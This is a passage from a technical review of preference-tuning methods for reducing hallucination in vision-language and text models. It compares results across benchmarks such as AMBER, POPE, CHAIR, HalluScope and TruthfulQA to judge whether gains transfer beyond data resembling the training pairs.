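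SeVa raised the AMBER yes/no score by 9.6 points but made captions slightly worse, while CSR removed more than half of the hallucinated captions but barely changed the yes/no score. A difference in difficulty between the benchmarks can't explain this contrast, since an easier benchmark would favour both methods. The pattern was the same with the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. SeVa gained 11.8 points on yes/no questions but raised the share of hallucinated captions by 11.8 points, while CSR halved the hallucinated captions and gained only 0.1 points on yes/no questions.

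Fu and colleagues think SeVa "likely" did well on questions because its training pairs are mostly questions and answers. They did not test this, which would have required applying SeVa's procedure to descriptions and checking whether its profile changed. They suggest no cause for CSR's profile.

One of their smaller experiments comes close to doing that, and the result doesn't favour the conjecture. They took 6,000 examples from a set of detailed image descriptions and made the rejected answers in two ways. The first added noise to the image, as SeVa does. The second let the model see only the 500 pieces of the image that it had attended to least. The noisy images raised the share of hallucinated captions from 51.2% to 62.8% and the AMBER yes/no score from 74.5 to 78.1. SeVa shows the same pattern, but here the training examples were descriptions. The second method gave 48.2% and 80.2. The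 format and the number of pairs were the same for both methods, so changing only how the rejected answers were made shifted the caption score by almost 15 points. SeVa's poor captions may therefore come from its noisy images rather than its question-and-answer format.

POPE is another reason to doubt that format explains SeVa's gain. It also uses yes-or-no questions, but SeVa gained only 0.7 points on it, slightly less than CSR. A model that starts at 86 may have little left to gain on POPE, but BPO's scores suggest another possible explanation, a bias toward answering "no". This bias has opposite effects on the two benchmarks' F1 scores, so it could explain why BPO gained 10 points on AMBER's yes-or-no questions but lost 3 on POPE. It could also explain some of SeVa's gain on AMBER.

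The methods also differ in dataset size. BPO used nearly 180,000 pairs and HDPO about 22,000. Amirloo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing POVID, RLHF-V and VLFeedback at equal size, but Fu and colleagues' table does not control for size.

### HDPO on tests built like its training data

All of HDPO's training pairs are descriptions, and Fu and colleagues built the rejected answers in three ways:

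- **Distraction.** The model describes the image from the pieces it attended to least, as in the experiment above.
- **Long descriptions.** They cut the last two sentences from a good description and have the model continue it three times. Phrases such as "Moreover" keep it from stopping early.
- **Conflict.** GPT-4o-mini changes details in a correct description, and they place the altered text before the question. The answer that the misled model gives becomes the rejected one.

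Fu and colleagues also built a test to match the conflict pairs. They had the untuned model describe about 200 AMBER images, had GPT-4o-mini alter the descriptions in the same way as for training, and put each altered description before a request to describe the image. The untuned model hallucinated in 85.1% of its answers. The rate was 86.1% with HA-DPO and with SeVa, 81.2% with BPO, and 52.0% with HDPO.

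This test shares its task format, type of error and generator of false text with the conflict pairs, so we can't tell from it whether HDPO trained the model to rely on the image over a misleading text, or only to ignore the kind of text that GPT-4o-mini writes in that position. Testing with misleading prefixes written by people would help distinguish between these explanations.

HDPO's gain is also less concentrated on this test than the raw drop suggests. The drop of 33 percentage points is larger than the 19-point drop on AMBER's ordinary descriptions, but the untuned model made many more errors on this test. As a share of errors, HDPO removed more on the ordinary test (55%) than on the one with misleading prefixes (39%). Fu and colleagues made a second matched test that asks for 800-word descriptions, similar to the long-description pairs. HDPO removed 53% of the hallucinated answers there,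 almost the same share as on ordinary descriptions. The evidence that matching the pairs to the test helps comes instead from comparing methods on the same test. HA-DPO removed about 15% of hallucinated answers on ordinary descriptions and 17% on long ones, but none on the test with misleading prefixes, where HDPO removed 39%.

Training on the conflict pairs alone barely changed the share of hallucinated captions, which went from 51.4% to 51.2%, so whatever skill or shortcut the model learned from them evidently doesn't help with ordinary captions. The same training raised the AMBER yes/no score from 74.5 to 78.1. Adding the long-description pairs lowered the share of hallucinated captions to 28.4%, and then adding the distraction pairs lowered it to 16.6%, though each step also added more data. Fu and colleagues don't report how the model trained only on conflict pairs did on the misleading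 prefixes, so we don't know how much of the drop from 85.1% to 52.0% those pairs caused.

HDPO also provides the strongest evidence that gains can appear on question formats absent from the training data. Its training data had no yes/no questions, but its AMBER yes/no score rose to 84.1, the same as SeVa's. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that HDPO addresses the underlying problem rather than one type of task. A shift towards answering "no" could explain part of the rise, but HDPO's POPE score rose slightly, whereas BPO's fell. On the 13-billion-parameter model, HDPO gained 8.2 points on yes/no questions, compared with 11.8 for SeVa. Training on the same format may therefore help, but a model can make most of the gain without it.

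### Pairs chosen by the benchmark's own metric

CHAIR-DPO, the method of Compagnoni and colleagues, uses the same scoring rule as the benchmarks that report CHAIR. Their strongest results come from the lowest β they tried. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with hallucinations fell from 50.6% to 14.4% on CHAIR-MSCOCO and from 47.4% to 8.6% on Object HalBench. On AMBER, which has its own images and object lists, it fell from 35.0% to 14.7%.

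These are reductions of 72%, 82% and 58%. The reduction is smallest on AMBER, which seems to be harder to improve on in general. HDPO has a similar gap (68% on CHAIR and 55% on AMBER), although CHAIR played no part in choosing its pairs. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AMBER's different object names matter, even though the other two tests use the COCO categories that were also used to select CHAIR-DPO's training pairs. HDPO's 16.6% of hallucinated captions is also close to CHAIR-DPO's 14.4%, so any advantage from training on the benchmark's own scoring rule appears to be small, though the two papers used separate training runs, which limits the comparison.

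The picture is different on general benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning along with perception:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | After | LLaVA-MORE-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hallucinated captions, CHAIR-MSCOCO (%)* | 50.6 | 14.4 | 51.2 | 11.8 |
| SEED-Bench, visual comprehension (%) | 61.6 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| MMMU, college subjects (%) | 34.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 36.8 |
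| Science-QA (%) | 69.0 | 69.3 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| AI2D, diagrams (%) | 56.4 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| MME perception (points) | 1,474 | 1,519 | 1,532 | 1,413 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed within two percentage points of its earlier accuracy on the four tests scored in per cent, and it gained on MME. LLaVA-MORE-8B, a version built on a newer language model, lost two to three points on three of those tests and also dropped on MME. Compagnoni and colleagues consider these losses acceptable given how much hallucination fell. The flat scores are weak evidence either way on whether the construction of rejected answers matters, because a model could stop inventing colours and positions without getting better at college physics.

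Hallucination tests that cover something other than named objects would give more direct evidence, but Compagnoni and colleagues didn't run any. All three of their hallucination benchmarks count objects in descriptions. They used only the generative part of AMBER, leaving out its yes/no questions about attributes and relations, and they didn't use POPE. MME's perception score includes questions about colour, number and position, but they report only the total. CHAIR-DPO's gains are therefore consistent with the model having learned to check for objects or to mention fewer of them. Its descriptions do cover somewhat fewer of the objects in the image.

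### From captions to stories

Another way to move away from the training data is to change the task, for example from describing a photograph to writing a story about it. CHAIR doesn't work for stories because it counts every invented character or prop as an error. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VOPE*, instead extract the objects from the model's story and ask the same model whether each one is in the image. If the model says that an absent object is there, the answer counts as a false claim. If it says that an object isn't there, the object counts as imagined, which is an error only if the object is in fact visible.

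The five methods for reducing hallucination applied to LLaVA-1.5 (DoLa, VCD, OPERA, HALC and VTI) change how the model produces its answer, not what it learned in training. None of them uses preference tuning, so the results can only suggest what might happen with a preference-tuned model.

Long and colleagues stress that no method made the model better at recognising its own imagined objects as imagined. VTI made it much worse at this, raising its error rate in stories from 13.6% to 25.5%. But VTI also lowered the rate of false claims, by 10.5 points in captions and 7.5 points in stories. VCD and HALC produced smaller reductions in captions, and about three-quarters or slightly more of each reduction carried over to stories. DoLa and OPERA had no reduction in captions to carry over.

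VTI could again be reducing false claims and increasing denials of visible objects by making the model say "no" more often. The measure of imagination errors also depends heavily on wording. When Long and colleagues asked whether an object was "physically depicted in the provided image", LLaVA-1.5's error rate in stories rose from 18.8% to 44.5%. Anyone applying VOPE to preference-tuned models would need to check more than one wording.

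### Questions with a false assumption

Methods differ most clearly on questions that assume an absent object is present, such as "What is the color of the chair?" when there is no chair. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark built around these questions. It also includes three kinds of simple question about whether an object is present. The untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B answers the simple questions fairly well but rejects false assumptions only 6% of the time.

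Their method, HalluVL-DPO, trains on 20,000 pairs, which include questions with false assumptions, questions with true ones, POPE-style questions and descriptions. For most pairs, the model writes both answers itself, guided by hints in the prompt towards a correct or an incorrect one. The table gives results for the weighted version, which gives more weight to pairs whose answers clearly differ in meaning. SENTINEL and OPA-DPO are earlier preference-tuning methods. SENTINEL uses object detectors to pick out sentences that mention absent objects, and OPA-DPO has GPT-4V make small corrections to the model's own answers.

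| LLaVA-1.5-7B | False assumptions rejected, HalluScope (%) | False assumptions rejected, CP-Bench (%) | Hallucinated captions, CHAIR (%) | POPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned* | 5.9 | 0.5 | 53.0 | 87.6 |
| SENTINEL | 4.8 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 86.8 |
| OPA-DPO | 15.9 | 16.6 | 10.2 | 84.3 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 84.7 | 73.5 | 14.8 | 85.7 |

SENTINEL has the best captions in the table, but it rejects false assumptions no more often than the untuned model. This is hard to reconcile with the view that preference tuning makes a model more accurate in general. A model that had learned to check every object it mentions against the image should also reject the assumption that there is a chair when the image has none. SENTINEL seems to help LLaVA-1.5 only when the model itself introduces the objects.

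HalluVL-DPO did well on both, but its training pairs also cover both. The training data shares HalluScope's format and type of error, and GPT-5 mini both supplied absent objects for the training data and wrote HalluScope's questions. The images don't overlap, since Khayatan and colleagues trained on computer-generated pictures and tested on COCO photographs. HalluVL-DPO kept most of its gain on CP-Bench, which is a partly independent test because other researchers wrote its questions, although Khayatan and colleagues modelled their training data on those researchers' method.

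Some of that gain comes from the model becoming more likely to reject any assumption, true or false. CP-Bench has as many true assumptions as false ones, and the share of true ones that the model accepted fell from 100% to 72.4%. Average accuracy across the two halves rose from 50.3% before training to 73.0% after. This improvement of about 23 points is much smaller than the 73 points on false assumptions alone, but it means that the tuned model can tell some true assumptions from false ones, which the untuned model could hardly do.

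POPE-style questions made up a fifth of HalluVL-DPO's training pairs, but its POPE accuracy fell by about two points. As with SeVa, training on the benchmark's question format did not produce a gain.

Training settings also matter more than readers might infer from tables like this. Khayatan and colleagues rebuilt an earlier method, Antidote, and trained it twice on pairs with the same composition. The model rejected 39.9% of HalluScope's false assumptions with Antidote's original settings and 81.8% with settings they found in their own search. A 40-point difference between two methods might therefore be unrelated to how their rejected answers were built.

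Khayatan and colleagues avoided this problem by removing one type of training pair at a time while keeping the base model and the total of 20,000 pairs fixed. Removing a type mostly hurt the benchmarks whose questions resembled it, as the matching account predicts.

The exception was what Khayatan and colleagues call attribute pairs, in which GPT-5 mini takes a correct answer and changes a detail, for example by turning blue and white lights into red and yellow ones. Removing these pairs lowered the scores on every benchmark. Removing another type of pair, which had the same kind of question but a rejected answer that came from a misleading hint, lowered scores on fewer benchmarks. The breadth of the gain thus seems to depend on how the rejected answers were built, even when the questions are alike. The main limitation is that the paper shows these results only in a chart that runs from the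 lowest score in the experiment to the highest on each benchmark, so small differences can look large.

### Many methods on the same few benchmarks

In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) report results for nine preference-based methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including their own, ViPSy. They use Object HalBench, AMBER and HallusionBench, which consists of yes/no questions with misleading or conflicting cues.

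| Method | Hallucinated answers, Object HalBench (%) | Hallucinated answers, AMBER (%) | HallusionBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned* | 51.3 | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 52.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| HALVA | 41.3 | 33.3 | 48.8 |
| HA-DPO | 39.0 | 30.9 | 48.1 |
| POVID | 31.6 | 28.7 | 46.5 |
| TPR | 11.0 | 20.4 | 39.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6 | 15.8 | 35.1 |
| OPA-DPO | 8.6 | 13.7 | 47.9 |
| SENTINEL | 5.3 | 13.6 | 47.6 |
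| ViPSy | 4.0 | 9.6 | 48.1 |

On average, the nine methods lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 29 points, but they also lowered accuracy on HallusionBench by 2 points. A method's gain on Object HalBench was a poor guide to its result on HallusionBench. HALVA had one of the smallest gains on Object HalBench and the best score on HallusionBench, while RLAIF-V had one of the largest gains and the worst score.

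HallusionBench may be too hard to tell us much about LLaVA-1.5. Guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, which is more than the untuned model managed. Results also vary between papers. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure that requires a model to get every version of a question right. It lists RLAIF-V at 26.9% and the untuned LLaVA-1.5 at 3.9%, which reverses their order in Nam and Jeong's table. Khayatan and colleagues, who add up three accuracies, found a 20-point gain for OPA-DPO, while Nam and Jeong found a 1-point gain on a single accuracy. Differences in scoring probably explain some of this variation, but it is still risky to call a method narrow because of one HallusionBench score.

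ViPSy varied who wrote the answers. For each pair, the model captions an image eight times, and an image generator turns the captions into new pictures. A larger model lists what each picture has in common with the original. The first model then writes eight descriptions using that list as a guide, and the larger model picks the best and the worst. This method lowered the average of five hallucination measures on Object HalBench and AMBER from 25.2 to 3.7.

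When other models wrote the eight descriptions, the average fell only to 15.6 with GPT-5 mini and 11.2 with the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The task, images and benchmarks were the same, so the overlap record would be almost identical. The construction method evidently affects the size of a gain for reasons other than resemblance to a benchmark. A likely reason is that a model learns more from mistakes it would make itself. But the chosen answers changed along with the rejected ones, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

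### Newer base models

LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates often, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Three of the methods also have results for newer models. One of them, Zou and colleagues' OPPO, adds a preference between images to the usual preference between answers. It trains the model to assign a higher probability to a correct answer when the relevant part of the image is enlarged, and a lower probability when the image is degraded.

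The next table shows the share of errors each method removes on a test close to its aim and on a more distant one. The close test is HalluScope's false assumptions for HalluVL-DPO, the average of the five hallucination measures for ViPSy, and the rate of hallucinated descriptions on AMBER for OPPO. The distant test is HallusionBench for HalluVL-DPO and OPPO, and the average of three general visual benchmarks for ViPSy.

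| Method | Base model | Errors removed, close test (%) | Errors removed, distant test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluVL-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84 | 3 |
| HalluVL-DPO | Qwen2-VL-7B | 59 | 2 |
| HalluVL-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31 | 1 |
| ViPSy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85 | 7 |
| ViPSy | Kimi-VL-A3B | 24 | 4 |
| ViPSy | InternVL3.5-8B | 22 | 2 |
| ViPSy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14 | 3 |
| ViPSy | mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 12 | 2 |
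| OPPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63 | 1 |
| OPPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9 | 2 |

Gains on the close tests are much smaller for newer models, while gains on the distant tests are small for all models. For ViPSy, the gap between the two narrows from 79 points on LLaVA-1.5 to about 10 on Qwen2.5-VL and mPLUG-Owl3. Results from LLaVA-1.5 alone therefore probably overstate how much preference tuning reduces hallucination in newer models and how concentrated the gains are on the close tests.

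The gap between the columns also reflects differences in difficulty between the two tests. Even comparisons within a column are imperfect. HalluVL-DPO's result for Qwen2.5-VL comes from training on pairs generated by Qwen2-VL, which may have reduced the gain.

OPPO's gains were also more even across benchmarks on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5. On Qwen2.5-VL, it removed 5% of the errors on POPE, 8% on MMHal-Bench, 9% on AMBER and 12% on Object HalBench. On LLaVA-1.5, it removed between 12% and 63%. Ordinary DPO, which Zou and colleagues ran for comparison, removed only 2% to 5% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors on the same four tests.

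The gains may be smaller partly because developers now deal with many of these errors before releasing a model. Khayatan and colleagues left Qwen3-VL out of their main experiments because it had already had much more training of this kind. Without further tuning, it rejected 81.6% of HalluScope's false assumptions, nearly as many as Qwen2-VL did after HalluVL-DPO (82.8%).

### Separating the rejected answers from the extra training

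The comparisons so far lack a model trained on the same chosen answers without the rejected ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, supply that baseline for medical images. They adapted nine variants of DPO to two models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. For each model, all nine variants and an ordinary fine-tuning run started from the same 10,000 instructions.

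All nine preference-tuning variants improved both models' accuracy on questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 38.7% to between 39.0% and 42.0%, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 41.0%. Only three variants beat ordinary fine-tuning on LLaVA-Med, and four did on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Most of the apparent benefit of preference tuning on these questions could therefore come from extra training on medical answers.

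Results were more mixed for captions and X-ray reports. In one variant, GPT-4o inserts hallucinations into the correct answer to make the rejected one. With LLaVA-Med, this variant reduced the share of reference statements that the model's captions contradicted from 19.6% to 13.9%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it slightly to 20.4%. But the share of reference statements that the model's X-ray reports covered fell from 15.8% to 11.0% with both methods. The rejected answers thus seem responsible for the better captions, and the extra training for the poorer reports. Comparing only with the original model would have suggested that preference tuning caused both changes.

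Two experts also reviewed 40 captions and 40 reports from four of the LLaVA-Med models. They found severe misreadings of the image in 82.5% of the original model's captions, 85% of the fine-tuned model's and 50% of the preference-tuned variant's with inserted hallucinations. For reports, the figures were 82.5%, 77.5% and 57.5%. Here preference tuning led to fewer severe misreadings than fine-tuning on both tasks, although minor ones became more common.

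Kim and colleagues then built pairs around four errors that the experts had found, such as confusing left with right or naming the wrong type of scan. They used keyword lists to find training examples where these errors could occur, and had GPT-4o change the keyword in the rejected answer. To test the result, they used the same kind of keyword matching to pick out the relevant questions:

| Questions about | Original LLaVA-Med (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Best of the nine variants (%) | Targeted pairs (%) |
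|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan or image | 49.8 | 56.2 | 63.6 | 69.4 |
| Left, right and position | 26.6 | 30.2 | 32.9 | 35.9 |
| Which body part | 40.3 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| Exact location in the body | 10.0 | 14.2 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| *All questions* | 38.7 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 45.5 |

The targeted pairs gave the best result in every row. Their lead over ordinary fine-tuning averages 7.0 points across the four groups and is 4.5 points on all questions together, which hints that the gain is somewhat concentrated in those groups. But the overall figure includes the targeted questions, and Kim and colleagues don't report a separate score for the rest, so we can't calculate how much larger the lead is on the targeted questions than on the others. Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples that the keyword lists selected might have produced part of the gain without any rejected answers, but they didn't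 test this. They also tested the targeted pairs only on questions, although the four errors came from the experts' review of captions and reports.

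## Comparing gains across benchmarks in text models

Studies of text models usually sample answers from the model being trained and reject those that an automatic fact checker ranks lower. Many benchmarks have the same model write new answers, so the false content in training and testing comes from the same source. If gains differ between such benchmarks, the topic, task or scoring rule is a more likely reason than the source of the false content. Only a few text studies also vary how the false content was made.

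### Biography pairs tested on four tasks

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two of Meta's chat models on biographies alone and tested them on other tasks. Each model wrote several biographies of the same famous person. Yuan and colleagues scored these with FActScore and paired higher-scoring biographies with lower-scoring ones, which produced about 2,750 pairs per model. They used four tests:

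- 44 biographies, scored with FActScore.
- 100 other long answers from a benchmark called FAVA, also scored with FActScore. One prompt asks about the company Hypermarcas.
- 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the 1921 prize).
- 946 short factual questions, such as "What languages did Mila Kunis speak as a child?"

The table shows the DPO results in per cent. Some models were also trained on a second kind of pair, either short questions or true-or-false statements.

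| Model and training pairs | Biographies | Other long answers | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLaMA-3-8B, untuned* | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Biographies | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| Biographies and short questions | 91.8 | 71.7 | 50.2 | 77.9 |
| Biographies and true-or-false statements | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |
| *LLaMA-2-7B, untuned* | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
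| Biographies | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Biographies and short questions | 87.5 | 64.7 | 29.2 | 71.6 |
| Biographies and true-or-false statements | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |

Training on biographies alone raised the biography score by more than 5 points for both models and the score for other long answers by 2 or 3 points. Accuracy on short questions fell by 3 or 4 points. The score on false premises fell by 27 points for LLaMA-3 but rose by 13 for LLaMA-2, which started from a low score.

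Yuan and colleagues repeated the training with four other preference-tuning algorithms. Counting DPO, they tested ten combinations of model and algorithm. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten, and the score for other long answers, written for the FAVA prompts, rose in nine. The short questions seem closer to the biographies in topic because some are about celebrities, but the FAVA prompts are closer in task and share the biographies' scoring rule. So the gains seem to depend more on the task or the scoring rule than on the topic.

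The false-premise results are harder to interpret because this test, unlike CP-Bench, has no true premises, so it can't reveal a bias toward objecting. LLaMA-2 shows some sign of such a bias. The algorithm with the largest gain on false premises (21 points) also had the largest loss on short questions (7 points), and the one with the smallest gain had the smallest loss.

The biography test is also imprecise because it has only 44 prompts. If the change in score had a standard deviation of 10 points across biographies, the average change would have a standard error of 1.5 points. DPO's gain of more than 5 points on each model would be distinguishable from noise, but many of the differences between algorithms would not.

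Yuan and colleagues give 8.47% as the maximum drop in performance, but their results include much larger drops. The figure matches the fall in LLaMA-3's average over all four tests, from 78.18 to 69.71, with the RSO algorithm. That average includes the gain on biographies. On false premises alone, the same model fell from 82.9% to 47.3%.

### Adding short questions or true-or-false statements

Yuan and colleagues built the short-question pairs from trivia questions about the people in the training data. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time and paired its conflicting answers. In all ten combinations, adding these pairs raised accuracy on short questions, by 10 points on average, and lowered the false-premise score, by 11 points on average. Most biography scores changed little.

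The models therefore improved on the test with the same task as the training pairs. The loss on false premises suggests that the pairs also made the models more likely to answer whatever they are asked. Every trivia question has an answer, so nothing in these pairs rewards questioning the premise.

For the other kind of pair, Yuan and colleagues split the biographies into single facts and asked the model whether each one was true. When its answers were inconsistent, they paired a right verdict with a wrong one. The false-premise test also requires spotting false statements. Compared with biographies alone, these pairs raised LLaMA-3's false-premise score by 10 to 32 points with all five algorithms. But they raised LLaMA-2's score with only two, so training on a similar task does not guarantee a gain.

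They also reduced LLaMA-3's score on other long answers with every algorithm. Yuan and colleagues recommend this combination, which they call APEFT, because it improves the average score across the four tests. For LLaMA-3, most of that improvement comes from the test on false premises.

### Did tuning change too little outside biographies?

Yuan and colleagues consider two reasons why training on biographies might fail on other kinds of prompt. In under-alignment, tuning hardly changes how the model answers those prompts. In over-alignment, the model learns a shortcut from the preference pairs and applies it where it does harm.

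To decide between them, they counted how many tokens (words or pieces of words) tuning had changed. The tuned model first writes an answer. At each position $i$, the untuned model receives the same preceding text, and they compare how highly each model ranks the token $t_i$ that the tuned model wrote:

$$\delta_i = \text{rank}_{\text{untuned}}(t_i) - \text{rank}_{\text{tuned}}(t_i)$$

The most likely token has rank 1. A token counts as shifted if $\delta_i$ is above zero, which means tuning moved it up the ranking. For example, if the untuned model ranks "1962" third and the tuned model ranks it first, $\delta_i$ is 2.

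Shifted tokens were about three times as common in biographies as in answers to FAVA prompts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is under-alignment.

This reasonably explains the small gains on FAVA, but it doesn't fit the losses. LLaMA-3's 27-point drop on false premises means it got at least 265 more questions wrong than before, so its behaviour there must have changed a good deal. The analysis didn't cover this case, since it was run only for LLaMA-2 on biographies and FAVA. A count of shifted tokens could also miss such a change, because one different word at the start of an answer can determine whether the model accepts the premise.

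Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When they trained LLaMA-2 on more biography pairs, its accuracy on short questions fell steeply, which would be unlikely if biography training had little effect on short answers. Training may change the model's answers too little on some tasks and make them worse on others.

### TruthfulQA examples in GRATH's prompts

*GRATH* (Chen, Song and Li, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of how the answers were made. After seeing six examples, the model writes a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school science questions from ARC-Challenge. The examples come from TruthfulQA, which is also the main benchmark. In one, the question is what the square root of a banana is, the correct answer begins with "I have no comment", and the incorrect answer is 42.

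This produced 1,092 pairs for Llama2-Chat-7B. After one round of DPO, the tuned model rewrote the correct answers, and a second round trained on the rewritten answers and the original incorrect ones. For comparison, Chen, Song and Li also trained on the right and wrong answers supplied with ARC. The TruthfulQA column shows how often the model gives the single correct option the highest probability.

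| Training | ARC (%) | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned* | 52.7 | 78.5 | 48.1 | 30.2 |
| Fine-tuning on ARC's correct answers | 51.9 | 76.7 | 45.9 | 22.4 |
| DPO on ARC's own answers | 63.0 | 81.8 | 44.0 | 36.7 |
| GRATH | 57.8 | 79.6 | 46.9 | 54.7 |

Both preference-tuned models trained on ARC questions, so the topic was the same. The model trained with ARC's own answers gained 10.2 points on ARC and 6.5 on TruthfulQA. GRATH, trained with answers modelled on TruthfulQA examples, gained 5.0 points on ARC and 24.5 on TruthfulQA. If we count each training set as matched to the benchmark its answers resemble, the matched gains average 17.4 points and the unmatched ones 5.8. The difference is 11.6 points whichever baseline we use, because each average includes one gain on each benchmark. However, GRATH's second round of training may account for some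 of its lead on TruthfulQA.

Fine-tuning on the correct answers alone lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8 points, so extra training on ARC can't explain the gains, which also required the incorrect answers.

Another experiment trained each version with one round of DPO on 700 pairs. Among the versions with ARC questions, the one with TruthfulQA examples did best. Replacing those examples with ones from another benchmark, or showing the model ARC's own answers as it wrote, made the tuned model less accurate on TruthfulQA.

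Wording alone may account for part of this. Chen, Song and Li also rewrote the answers to 700 of TruthfulQA's own questions in Shakespearean English, trained on them, and tested on the remaining 117 questions. The more heavily they rewrote the answers, the less accurate the tuned model became. The rewriting should not have changed which answers were true, although heavy rewriting may have garbled some of them. They also found that some of GRATH's "correct" answers were false, and suggest that the model learns from the relative difference between the two answers in each pair. That difference could include style as well as accuracy, and a model can often guess TruthfulQA's correct option without seeing the question.

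The gain did not extend to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where GRATH lowered Llama2-Chat-7B's score by 1 point. With another model, Zephyr, GRATH raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 11.6 points but lowered the MMLU score by 9.3, from 60.7% to 51.4%. Chen, Song and Li call the losses a slight trade-off, which seems too mild a description of Zephyr's.

### Context-DPO and its own benchmark

*GRATH* uses the benchmark only as a source of examples for its pairs. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the pairs directly from their own benchmark, ConFiQA. It tests whether a model follows a supplied passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, as it might have to when a search tool returns newer information.

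They start with facts from Wikidata, a public database, and have GPT-4 write a passage around them. Then they replace the key names. In one altered passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the leader of the United States. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country. The chosen answer follows the passage and ends with Komšić, while the rejected one follows the real facts and ends with Charles III. The rejected answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination here because the supplied text doesn't support it.

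Bi and colleagues tested four models on ConFiQA and three other benchmarks. The Natural Questions test uses an earlier research group's method to alter passages so that they support a false answer. MQuAKE states altered facts as instructions and asks questions that depend on them. These are averages over the four models, with three worked examples in the prompt for MQuAKE:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Errors removed (%) |
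|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, one-step questions | 40.2 | 78.7 | 64 |
| ConFiQA, multi-step questions | 25.5 | 52.8 | 37 |
| Natural Questions, altered passages | 55.2 | 93.6 | 86 |
| MQuAKE | 63.0 | 78.2 | 41 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.8 | 42.2 | None |

The gain on Natural Questions was as large in percentage points as the gain on ConFiQA's one-step questions, and larger as a share of errors. So the models hadn't just learned to recognise ConFiQA's passages or answer templates. However, the scoring on Natural Questions is more lenient, because an answer that names both the passage's answer and the real one counts as following the passage, which it doesn't on ConFiQA. Before tuning, at least 30% of Llama-3's answers on Natural Questions named both.

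Natural Questions also differs only partly in construction from the other benchmark, because both replace a true name in the passage with a false one. A model could do well on both by preferring whichever answer conflicts with its memory. Testing with unaltered passages would show whether it can also follow a passage that agrees with its memory or adds something new. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively tested their method in typical uses of retrieved text.

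The gains seem to come from the rejected answers. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the average score on ConFiQA's one-step questions by only 1 point, compared with 39 for Context-DPO. However, this fine-tuning changed the models so little on every test that the training may have been too light for a fair comparison.

The flat TruthfulQA score shows that following a passage is a separate skill from resisting popular misconceptions. Bi and colleagues present the flat score as a good result, since the models lost little accuracy when they had no passage to follow. The score also means that learning to follow a passage didn't make the models more truthful in general.

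### Long answers on other topics

In more recent work on long answers, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found broad transfer between topics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before it answers. A larger model wrote the training questions, using examples from real user conversations and from LongFact, a benchmark of questions that call for several paragraphs. The preference pairs came from Llama's own answers, ranked by VeriScore, which works like FActScore but checks claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia.

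After fine-tuning and DPO, the share of claims that VeriScore judged correct rose on all six benchmarks of long answers, from 45.0% to 67.8% on average. The gain was 19.7 points on LongFact, which had supplied example questions, and 20.7 on biographies. The largest gain was 28.7 points, on Factory, a benchmark of difficult questions. These results show no sign that gains were concentrated on the topics or prompts closest to the training data.

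About half of the average gain came from the fine-tuning stage, before the model had seen any rejected answers. All six tests also ask for long answers and use the same scoring method that was used to choose the pairs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore with different language models in training and in testing, which guards against errors specific to one checker but not against weaknesses of the method itself, such as crediting true claims that have little to do with the question. GPT-4o preferred the overall quality of the DPO model's answers to that of the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

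However, a gain doesn't require the scoring rules to match. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) chose pairs without a fact checker in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*. Their method, ACPO, samples 30 answers to each LongFact question and groups similar sentences. An answer gains a point for each sentence that recurs across answers and loses a point for each isolated one. The highest-scoring answer is used as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

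They compared ACPO with FactAlign, a method that uses FActScore's labels in training, and scored both with FActScore:

| Model and test | Untuned (%) | FactAlign (%) | ACPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
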